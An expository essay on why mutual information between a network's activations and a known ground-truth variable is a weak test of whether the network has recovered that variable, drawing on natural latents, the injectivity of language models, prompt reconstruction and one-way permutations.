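# Why mutual information between activations and a ground-truth variable is a weak test of recovery

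## The test and why it seems reasonable

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers use it to find out how much information a neural network has kept about some quantity of interest. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's list. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the activations represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

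One way to study whether a network has recovered a variable, meaning that it has come to represent that variable, is to train it on simulated data. The designer picks a ground-truth variable Y and writes a simulator around it. Y often summarises many low-level details, as the temperature of a simulated gas summarises the motion of its particles. The network receives observations X from the simulator and trains on some task, typically prediction. The designer then records T, the vector of activations at a chosen layer, for many inputs. Because the simulator supplies Y for every input, an obvious way to test for recovery is to compute I(T;Y), the mutual information between T and Y.

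In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an experiment of this kind. To test whether different learners converge on the same abstractions, he proposed training a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and looking for them inside the trained model. The hypothesis is that a small summary of a system usually holds everything about it that matters far away, that human concepts are such summaries, and that many different learners arrive at roughly the same ones. In a box of balls that bounce without losing energy, for example, chaos soon makes each ball's position unpredictable, and the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth wrote that how to check efficiently whether a system has learned a particular abstraction was an unsolved problem.

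*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) fixes both a set of hidden variables and the projection that mixes them, in order to measure how much of the original a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features) recovers. Studies with known variables already use mutual information as a score. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025), a study of recordings from two macaques, uses the Mutual Information Gap, which it describes as widely adopted. This metric is high when one latent variable holds much more information about a known factor than any other does.

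### Entropy, mutual information and decoders

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty. For a variable with finitely many values, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the values y and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning T.

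Mutual information is the difference I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T). Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and T is a report of the result that is right 90% of the time. Then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|T) is 0.47 bits, and I(T;Y) is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(T) − H(T|Y). A more general definition, which also covers continuous activations, uses the ratio of how often each pair of values occurs to how often it would occur if T and Y were independent. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio. In the coin example, matching pairs occur 1.8 times as often as they would by chance and mismatched pairs 0.2 times as often, so the average is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits.

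An injective map sends different inputs to different outputs, so one can in principle reconstruct the input from the output. Doubling is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

A decoder, or probe, is a separate model that an experimenter trains to predict Y from T while the network stays fixed. For the unreliable report, a decoder that repeats T is right 90 percent of the time.

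### What recommends mutual information

Mutual information is easier to compare across variables than accuracy. If Y is a fair coin flip, a decoder that predicts it from T with 90 percent accuracy has extracted information about Y. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a decoder can reach the same accuracy by ignoring T and always answering "heads". The first decoder's predictions carry 0.53 bits about Y, and the second's carry none. Mutual information also cannot exceed H(Y), because T cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than there was to begin with. For the fair coin, H(Y) is 1 bit, so the first decoder scores 0.53 out of a possible 1.

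Mutual information also detects dependence of any shape. Suppose an activation T takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and Y is T squared. The correlation between them is zero, although T determines Y completely. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the whole entropy of Y. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) explains that, in general, mutual information is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. An experimenter can lose this advantage by simplifying the calculation. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies mutual information to a trained network's bottleneck layer, but treats all the states as Gaussian and works from their covariances, which, as the paper notes, captures only linear dependence. That formula gives zero for T and Y in the example above.

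Mutual information is attractive as a test of recovery mainly because the score does not depend on the format in which a network stores a variable. Nothing requires a network to store a temperature in degrees Celsius, in a single unit, or with the sign that a physicist would choose. It may store a logarithm, or spread the value over a hundred units, and correlation with one chosen unit could miss this. Mutual information does not change when an injective map re-encodes T, which *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves for continuous injective maps. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a simple derivation for smooth invertible maps. The change of variables multiplies the joint density and the marginal density of T by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Many other measures of dependence, including those based on correlation, lack this invariance.

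*MINE* (2018), which introduced a way to estimate mutual information with a neural network, makes a looser version of the claim. It considers variables of the form Y = f(T) + noise and describes the score as dependent only on the amount of noise, whatever the function f, giving x, x³ and sin x as examples. Measuring from T or from f(T) does give exactly the same score, I(T;Y) = I(f(T);Y), but that score still depends on f. Cubing a number between −1 and 1 pushes it towards zero, so the same amount of noise hides more of it.

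### Natural latents and the case for ignoring format

A theorem about when two learners must share a concept gives a further reason to accept a measure that does not depend on how a variable is encoded. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different internal variables, or latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other uses.

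When observations are split into two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent satisfies mediation if the parts are independent given its value, and redundancy if each part alone is enough to determine its value. A natural latent satisfies both. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and given that reading, the motion of molecules in one half provides almost no further information about the other half. Another example is the unknown bias of a die. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* points out that with 2,000 rolls, either the first or the second thousand is enough to estimate the bias, and the two batches are independent given the bias.

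The central theorem is that two natural latents of the same system are isomorphic, meaning that each is an injective re-encoding of the other. To prove it, suppose that T mediates between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent given T, and that Y is redundant, so that each part determines it. Then T must also determine Y, so H(Y|T) = 0. If Y also mediates and T is also redundant, the same argument with T and Y swapped gives H(T|Y) = 0. The theorem does not imply that the two latents share a format.

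Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If T falls short of mediation by a bits and Y falls short of redundancy by b bits for each part, then H(Y|T) is at most a + 2b bits. Their example is a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. T is the bias, which mediates exactly. Y is the median of the first batch, in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Y, most of it from coins whose bias is close to one half. The theorem then limits H(Y|T) to about 0.12 bits. Since Y has an entropy of 1 bit, its mutual information with T is at least 0.88 bits.

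Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that an agent must use a natural latent if it wants a guarantee that holds for every possible partner. A partner may use X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. The agent's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant by definition.

Attaching the result of an unrelated coin flip to a natural latent gives a variable that still mediates, but neither part of the system determines it, so it fails the redundancy condition above. It does satisfy an older definition, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic and which requires only that once one part is known, the other adds no information about the latent. Under that definition, two natural latents can differ by any amount of unrelated noise, so the isomorphism fails. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic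 Natural Latent)* offered a proof in August 2025 that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind, but a step in it turned out to be invalid. A year later Lorell, working with language models, published a computer-checked proof in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof bounds the stricter latent's total error at 1,771 times that of the looser one, a factor that contributors to the discussion soon cut to 96. Numerical work suggests that the true factor is near 2, in which case using the stricter definition would add little error.

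The theory supplies a definition of success for the designer's experiment. Let Y be a natural latent of the simulated environment, and let T, the trained network's activations, be the other agent's latent. The network has the same concept as the designer if H(Y|T) and H(T|Y) are both near zero. However, the theorem concerns ideal agents whose latents explain all the dependence between the parts, so an experimenter would have to check that a given layer does so.

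Comparing I(T;Y) with H(Y) tests only the first of these two conditions. Because I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), the score reaches H(Y) exactly when T determines Y. The second condition, that Y determines T, holds only when the score also reaches H(T), which a comparison with H(Y) alone can't establish. For example, if T consists of a fair coin Y and a second, independent fair coin, the score is a perfect 1 bit out of 1, but H(T|Y) is also 1 bit.

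### Eleven coin flips

A small example lets us compute every quantity exactly. Let X be eleven flips of a fair coin. There are 2,048 equally likely sequences, so H(X) is 11 bits. One ground-truth variable is the majority, heads or tails, which always exists because eleven is odd. Another is the parity, whether the number of heads is odd. Swapping heads and tails in all eleven flips reverses the majority, and swapping them in any single flip reverses the parity, so each variable splits the sequences into two halves of 1,024 and has an entropy of 1 bit.

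The majority and the parity differ in how information about them is spread across the flips. One flip carries 0.044 bits about the majority. Ten flips carry 0.75 bits, because they determine the majority unless they split five against five, which happens about a quarter of the time. Ten or fewer flips carry no information about the parity, but all eleven together carry the full bit.

Neither variable is a natural latent of the flips. Separate flips of a fair coin are independent, and only a constant can be determined from each of two independent parts on its own. The example therefore has no bearing on whether different learners converge. A test of the measure requires only a known Y, a known X and a score that can be computed by hand, and the example has all three.

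Suppose a network receives the eleven flips, and an exact calculation at some layer gives I(T;Y) = 1 bit for the majority or for the parity. An observer with unlimited computing power could then determine Y from T without error. Some researchers mean more than this by recovery. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) look for the world's latent variables up to a linear map, which is a much narrower class of re-encodings than the injective ones. Which conclusions about recovery does a high I(T;Y) support?

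## Networks that keep all the information in their input

A high I(T;Y) shows that the layers between the input X and T have preserved the information that X carries about Y. Many networks preserve this information with almost any weights, including their random initial weights. This follows from the data processing inequality and the case in which it becomes an equality.

### The data processing inequality

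In the designer's experiment, the network receives only X from the simulator, so T depends on Y only through X. The variables form a chain, Y → X → T. By the inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing X cannot add information about Y.

T is computed from X, so it adds no information about Y once X is known, and H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,T). Knowing more cannot raise average uncertainty, so H(Y|X,T) ≤ H(Y|T). Therefore H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|T), and subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives I(X;Y) ≥ I(T;Y). The proof still works if the network adds its own random noise, because that noise is independent of X and Y.

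The second step relies on mutual information never being negative. Mutual information is the average of ln [p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)], so its negative is the average logarithm of the inverted ratio, p(x)p(y) / p(x,y). Because ln z is at most z − 1, this average logarithm is at most the average of the inverted ratio, minus 1. The average of the inverted ratio is the sum of p(x)p(y) over the pairs that occur, which is at most 1, so mutual information is at least zero. Applying the same argument separately to the cases that share each value of T shows that learning X as well as T cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about Y.

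The proof also shows that the loss, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), equals H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T), which is the information X adds about Y once T is known. This is zero if X can be reconstructed from T, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) at every layer whose activations are an injective function of the input. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, so it covers trained and untrained networks equally.

In a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, the inequality applies at every layer. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write it as I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) and so on down to the output. If all the layers are injective, all these terms are equal.

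Equality can hold even when the network is not injective. Suppose T is the number of heads in the eleven coin flips. T has only 12 possible values and an entropy of 2.78 bits, against 11 bits for X, so it discards most of the information in the input. The number of heads still determines both the majority and the parity, so T's mutual information with each is 1 bit. Statisticians call T a sufficient statistic for Y when it keeps all the information X has about Y.

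### Eleven flips through an untrained layer

A single unit receives the eleven flips, with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1. It multiplies each flip by a weight, adds the results and applies tanh, a smooth function that always increases with its input. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, and the unit is not trained.

Two sequences give the same output only if their weighted sums are equal. That requires the weights of the flips on which they differ, each with a plus or minus sign, to add up to exactly zero. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero for any given pair of sequences. There are only about 2.1 million pairs, so the probability that any of them share an output is also zero. The unit therefore has 2,048 different outputs, and an observer with a table of them can read off all eleven flips. I(T;Y) is 1 bit whether Y is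 the majority or the parity.

Mutual information with the activations is also at its maximum for every other yes-or-no variable that the flips determine, where the maximum is the variable's own entropy. There are 2^2048 such variables, and most of them pick out an arbitrary set of sequences. Because mutual information is at its maximum for all of them, it cannot identify one that the network has learned.

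A unit can still keep all the information in its input after training. If it learns to predict the majority, its eleven weights will be nearly equal, because each input bit matters equally. Unless the weights are exactly equal, or cancel exactly in some other way, the unit still has 2,048 distinct outputs, and its mutual information with the parity is still 1 bit. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, point out that with finitely many inputs, the mutual information I(T;Y) can change only when two inputs that had different activations come to have the same ones, or the reverse. Otherwise it stays the same however much the weights change.

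With equal weights and a hard threshold in place of tanh, the unit outputs 1 for a majority of heads and 0 for a majority of tails. It scores 1 bit for the majority, as the untrained unit did, but only 0.044 bits for the parity, because the threshold discards the rest of the information in the input. H(T|Y) is 10 bits for the untrained unit and zero for the threshold unit, so the second condition from the theory of natural latents distinguishes the two units, while I(T;Y) for the majority does not.

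### Continuous inputs

Discussions of deterministic networks often conflate two claims that hold under different conditions. One is that I(X;T) is infinite, and the other is that I(T;Y) equals its maximum, I(X;Y).

Amjad and Geiger proved that I(X;T) is infinite at every layer, for almost every choice of weights, when the input has a continuous distribution and the activation function meets one of two conditions. The function must either have a continuous and strictly positive derivative, as tanh does, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed limits, as the leaky ReLU does. It is enough for part of the input distribution to have a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded region. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so an exact reading of T gives unlimited bits about X, even when the layer has a single unit.

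When Y has finitely many values, I(T;Y) is finite because it cannot exceed H(Y). It can also be less than I(X;Y), even in a network where I(X;T) is infinite. Suppose X consists of two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and Y is the sign of the second. Let T be their sum. T is a continuous variable computed from X, so I(X;T) is infinite. But a sum of 0.3 could come from a positive or a negative second number, so I(T;Y) is only 0.36 bits, while I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the layer instead has two units with random weights, an observer can almost surely solve for both numbers, and I(T;Y) rises to 1 bit.

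For continuous inputs, equality for every possible Y usually requires layers at least as wide as the input. For a finite set of inputs, one unit can be enough, as with the eleven flips. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy apply the finite case to the common practice of treating X as a uniform draw from n recorded examples. If the activation functions are injective, then I(X;T) = log n and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) for almost all weights. The falls in I(X;T) reported during training, which a later section covers, therefore cannot be falls in the true quantity in such networks.

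If we treat the recorded examples as the whole distribution and each input occurs once, the input determines its label. The ceiling, I(X;Y), then equals H(Y), even if the labels are random.

### Networks that are invertible by design

Some networks are injective by design, such as normalizing flows and reversible residual networks (von Strauss, 2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*). A reversible block splits its input into two halves, a and b. It computes a′ = a + F(b) and then b′ = b + G(a′), where F and G are ordinary small networks. Inverting the block means computing b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). The block is invertible even if F and G discard information, because the inverse only runs them forwards.

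In 2018 the image classifier i-RevNet applied this idea to large photographs. Its layers are invertible up to the final projection onto class scores, and it classified about as accurately as comparable ordinary networks. A good classifier therefore doesn't have to gradually discard information irrelevant to the class, such as the background of a photograph. At every invertible layer, I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y) for any property Y of the photograph, and this was already true before training.

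### Language models are almost always injective

Standard language models are not designed to be invertible, and several of their parts map different inputs to the same output. For example, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by a measure of their spread, so adding the same constant to every coordinate leaves its output unchanged. Even so, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these models almost never map two different prompts to the same representation.

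Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. Such a model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each position. At each layer, attention lets a position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. T is the vector at the last position of the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token. The theorem assumes:

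- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so that the number of possible prompts is finite
- vectors with at least four coordinates and at least one attention head in each block
- activation functions that are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series
- random initial weights from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution
- any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1

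Under these assumptions, with probability one over the initial weights, every possible prompt has a different value of T. The assumption about activation functions is realistic, since all 18 widely used models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked satisfied it.

The proof extends the argument about the random unit and the eleven flips. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their values of T is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, because sums, products, quotients with nonzero denominators and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different values of T rules out the first possibility.

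For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct a setting of the weights that gives them different values of T. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off the transformer's blocks, so that T is the vector for the last token plus the vector for its position, and choose those vectors so that T differs. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first place where the prompts differ. The weights that make these two prompts collide therefore have no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision also have no volume, and a random draw almost surely misses them.

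Gradient descent has probability zero of moving the weights onto this thin set in any finite number of steps. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. To cause collisions with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a region with volume into a set without any. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives determines how the step scales volume near a given point. This determinant is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and it is not zero when all weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set without volume. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot flatten a region. The weights therefore still have a distribution with a density after one step, and the same argument applies to each later step.

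The result holds for any sequence of training examples and targets, so a model trained on scrambled text would be as injective as one trained on real text, and injectivity is therefore no evidence of learning. The result has exceptions, but someone would have to construct them deliberately. For instance, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding vector, prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they contain produce the same activations.

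Two later papers extend the theorem. Von Strauss shows that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every choice of weights, or almost no choice of weights produces a collision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small change to the proof that covers the model's next-token probabilities, which would then identify the whole prompt in principle.

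### Searching for collisions

The theorem is about exact real numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six existing language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared all roughly 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions at any layer, counting two vectors as identical if they lay within about one millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The closest pairs they examined were pieces of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end.

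In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions. Such searches cover a tiny part of all possible prompts, as von Strauss notes of a similar experiment, so the results support injectivity in practice but don't prove it.

In another test, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so the passage is irrelevant to the prediction. The vectors at the last position still differed for every passage, and in Mistral-7B the closest two were 3.5 apart in the final layer. The mutual information between these vectors and any property of the passage, such as whether it mentions a river, would therefore be at its maximum,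 even though the model doesn't need that property to predict the next word.

### Reconstructing the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses injectivity to reconstruct a prompt from the activations at one layer. It needs the vector at every position, although the theorem shows that the last vector alone identifies the prompt. Their paper leaves open how to reconstruct the prompt efficiently from only the last vector.

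SIPIT recovers a prompt's tokens from left to right. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. Each later vector depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, which are already known, so the same search works there. Recovering n tokens takes at most n times the vocabulary size in trials. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and in tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with over an hour for trying tokens in random order.

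Other decoders recover less from the same activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also worked from left to right on GPT-2 Small, with prompts of 10 tokens. At each position they adjusted a continuous vector until the model's activations matched the target, then looked for the nearest real tokens. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with a budget of 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. A setting that used less compute recovered 35% of prompts from web text and 10% of those from Wikipedia. Most of the errors were common function words with a leading space, whose embeddings lie close to many others.

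In the same study, SIPIT recovered all 100 comparison prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster per token. If the activations identify the prompt, I(X;T) equals H(X) in all of these runs, so the differences in success come only from the search.

### Where information really disappears

The theorem leaves several ways for a network to lose information, and in each of them I(T;Y) can fall below its ceiling.

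A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, which merges many inputs. ReLU is not real-analytic, so the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover it, and von Strauss places it slightly outside his own formal results. For the eleven flips, a single ReLU unit with random weights outputs zero for exactly half of the sequences, because reversing all the flips reverses the sign of the sum. The parity score then falls from 1 bit to between 0.5 and 1. Adding units quickly recovers the lost information, since two sequences give the same output only if no unit separates them. With twenty random ReLU units, the chance that at least one pair of the 2,048 sequences gives the same output is below one in a thousand.

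Pooling, which replaces several activations with one summary, can lose much of the relevant information or none of it. Averaging the eleven flips is equivalent to counting heads, so it preserves both the majority and the parity. The maximum shows only whether there was at least one head, and the mutual information with either variable drops to about 0.0005 bits.

Quantization, or rounding to fewer digits, can merge inputs whose activations are close together. Suppose a unit stores the eleven flips as the digits of a binary fraction, such as 0.10110010111. Dropping the last digit leaves ten flips, so the majority score falls to 0.75 bits and the parity score to zero. Rounding merges no inputs if the step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between the activation vectors of any two inputs and d is the number of coordinates (Von Strauss).

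In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions with activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations, and a network with rounded weights can still output very many different values.

Floating-point numbers are also rounded, which limits injectivity on any real computer. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can hold at most 65,536 bits. A token chosen at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long. Real text is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token.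 A yes-or-no Y needs only one bit, far below the 65,536-bit limit.

Near-collisions are another practical limit. *TIDE* (2026) reports that when two rare tokens both have poorly trained embeddings, the model's activations for them stay very close until the last few layers. The activations would still be distinct in exact arithmetic, and the true I(T;Y) would count them as distinct, but a little rounding or noise might make them indistinguishable.

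Noise removes information without fully merging inputs. Suppose a unit outputs the number of heads, and noise adds 1 a quarter of the time and subtracts 1 a quarter of the time. The score falls to 0.65 bits for the majority and 0.01 bits for the parity, because an error of 1 always reverses the parity but affects the majority only when heads and tails are nearly tied. If the unit multiplied the count by ten before the noise was added, neither score would fall, so noise makes the score depend on format.

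*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studies adding noise to a language model's stored activations to keep them private. An algorithm that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean activations recovered none after Bell added noise that was largest in the coordinates to which the model's predictions were least sensitive. Even when the algorithm cannot reconstruct a whole prompt, I(T;Y) may be above zero for a particular Y, because a coarse property such as the topic may survive. None of the 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise that Bell tested at single layers combined moderate privacy with moderately accurate predictions.

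Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe networks that include noise in every unit, both in training and in use. I(T;Y) then depends on the weights, and such networks perform about as well as deterministic ones. Adding noise only when measuring an ordinary network is less satisfactory, because the result depends on a noise level the experimenter chose, which plays no part in the network's computation.

### A low score rules recovery out

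High mutual information is still necessary for recovery. If T determines Y, then I(T;Y) = H(Y). So if the true mutual information is below H(Y), T does not determine Y, and no decoder can recover Y exactly from T.

For a yes-or-no variable Y, Fano's inequality uses H(Y|T), the uncertainty about Y that remains given T, to set a minimum error rate. If a decoder is wrong with probability e, then H(Y|T) is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. In the earlier example of a report that is right 90% of the time, H(Y|T) is 0.47 bits, so no decoder can be wrong less than 10% of the time. The threshold unit that outputs the majority leaves 0.956 bits of uncertainty about the parity, so any decoder that reads the parity from it must be wrong at least 37.7% of the time.

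A low I(T;Y) may be due to the environment rather than the network. If the simulator's observations are noisy, I(X;Y) may be well below H(Y), and by the data processing inequality I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). An experimenter can often compute I(X;Y) from the simulator before training anything. The difference between I(X;Y) and I(T;Y) is exactly how much information about Y the layers up to T have discarded. I(T;Y) is therefore informative for layers that must discard something, such as one that outputs a short discrete code, one with noise, or one much narrower than a continuous input.

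The conclusion applies only to the activations that T includes. A transformer's vector at the last position initially depends only on the last token and its position. If the tokens are the eleven flips, this vector carries 0.044 bits about the majority and nothing about the parity. One layer of attention can bring in the other ten flips and raise both values to 1 bit. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the later vector depends on the earlier vectors at all positions. Low mutual information at one position or unit shows that Y is not recoverable there, but Y may be recoverable from the rest of the layer.

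## Information present, information accessible, information used

A researcher who reports that a network has recovered a variable may mean any of four things about the activations T and the ground-truth variable Y:

- **Present:** T determines Y, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out Y from T.
- **Accessible:** a decoder of limited power, such as a linear one, can read Y from T.
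- **Isolated:** some part of T, such as a single unit, carries Y and little else.
- **Used:** the network relies on Y to produce its output.

I(T;Y) measures only how much information about Y is present in T. Suppose a layer stores the eleven coin flips, one per unit, and the network's output is a copy of the first flip. The majority is present, and a decoder that counts heads can access it. It is not isolated, because no single unit holds it. The network doesn't use it either, because reversing the other ten flips would not change the output. I(T;Y) is 1 bit, the same as it would be if the majority were isolated and used.

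Whether a variable is isolated depends on what counts as a part of T. If any function of T counted, every variable that is present would also be isolated, because Y would be such a function. A researcher therefore has to restrict the parts in advance, for example to single units. Claims about use raise a similar difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the claim that a system carries out a computation as a causal claim, and ask which mappings between the physical system and the computational model to admit.

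A layer T is isomorphic to Y when H(Y|T) = 0 and H(T|Y) = 0. Comparing I(T;Y) with H(Y) tests only the first condition, that all the information about Y is present in T. A layer that also meets the second contains no other information. If Y is a yes-or-no variable, such a layer takes only two values, and a decoder only has to learn which one means yes. But if Y has very many values, T can meet both conditions and still encode Y in a way that nobody can decode in practice.

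### Scrambling the eleven flips

A permutation of the 2,048 possible sequences assigns each one a new sequence, with no two sharing the same one. Suppose an experimenter draws a permutation at random, applies it to the eleven flips, and records the result as eleven bits. This scrambled code is T. The experimenter keeps the same permutation for every input, just as a network keeps its weights. (With a fresh, unrecorded permutation each time, T would be independent of the flips and its mutual information with them would be zero.)

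Someone with a table of the permutation can look up the original flips, so I(T;Y) is still 1 bit when Y is the majority. But the 1,024 codes that stand for a majority of heads are now an arbitrary half of the 2,048. Describing which half takes about 2,042 bits on average, nearly one bit per code, whereas "count the heads" was enough before the permutation.

A single original flip agrees with the majority 62.3% of the time. A single scrambled bit typically agrees 49% to 51% of the time, and the best of the eleven agrees about 52% of the time. Scrambling also removes the contrast between majority and parity. Ten of the original flips carry 0.75 bits of information about the majority and none about parity, while ten of the scrambled bits carry about 0.50 bits about each.

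A linear decoder does little better. It takes a weighted vote of the eleven bits, and there are fewer than 2^97 different votes, against about 2^2042 ways to split the codes into equal halves, so almost certainly none of the votes matches the scrambled majority exactly. The probability that a particular vote is right on more than 64% of the codes is below 2^−115. Summed over all the votes, the probability that any of them is right on more than 64% is less than one in 100,000.

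The experimenter could also choose a permutation that makes the majority easier to read. In a sorted code, the first bit is the majority and the other ten bits index the 1,024 sequences with that majority. The table compares these encodings with the threshold unit from the previous section, which outputs only the majority.

| Activations T | I(T;Y) for the majority | H(T given Y) | Best single bit | Best weighted vote |
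|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flips | 1 bit | 10 bits | 62.3% | 100% |
| Sorted code | 1 bit | 10 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled code | 1 bit | 10 bits | about 52% | at most 64% |
| Threshold unit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The majority is present in all four cases, but it is isolated only in the sorted code and the threshold unit. A linear decoder can recover it in every case except the scrambled code. Neither entropy column distinguishes the scrambled code from the sorted one.

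### One-way permutations

A computer can store a table of 2,048 codes, so the scrambled flips are only a mild obstacle. In 2023, critics of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions used a more severe example to argue that its theorems miss something essential. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The theorems about natural abstractions are statements about quantities such as entropy and mutual information.
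2. These quantities do not depend on how a variable is encoded.
3. The encoding can determine whether a variable is of any practical use. A one-way permutation is an invertible function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If f is such a function, the mutual information between X and f(X) is H(X), the maximum, yet f(X) is no help in working out X.
4. When people say that two minds have learned the same abstraction, they mean that translating between the two versions is relatively easy. The hope that shared abstractions would make AI systems easier to align depends on this meaning.

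The critics concluded that information theory alone cannot even express the claim that different minds learn the same abstractions. They thought most of the theorems might carry over to a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits, but that this could require significant additional work.

Modular exponentiation is a standard candidate for a one-way permutation. For a prime p and a suitable base g, it maps x to T, the remainder when g to the power x is divided by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, the numbers 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each appears exactly once. If p has 600 digits, computing T from x takes at most about 4,000 multiplications. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that, for well-chosen primes, no ordinary computer can recover x from T in a feasible time.

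Even here, some properties of x are easy to read from T. Let x be equally likely to be any number from 1 to p − 1. To find out whether x is even, raise T to the power (p − 1)/2 and take the remainder. The result is 1 if x is even and p − 1 if it is odd. Whether x lies in the upper half of its range is another yes-or-no property with an entropy of 1 bit, and T determines it too. But a quick way of reading this property from T would break the whole function, because it would allow someone to recover x as follows:

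- Test whether x is even. If it is odd, divide T by g (modulo p), which lowers x by 1.
- T now has two square roots, both quick to compute. Their exponents are x/2 and x/2 + (p − 1)/2.
- Use the test for the upper half to pick the root whose exponent is x/2, and start again with that root as T.

Each round halves x, so after about 2,000 rounds the odd and even answers give x in binary. If recovering x is infeasible, so is reliably telling whether x is in the upper half. I(T;Y) is 1 bit for both properties, but a laptop can read one from T almost instantly and nobody can feasibly read the other.

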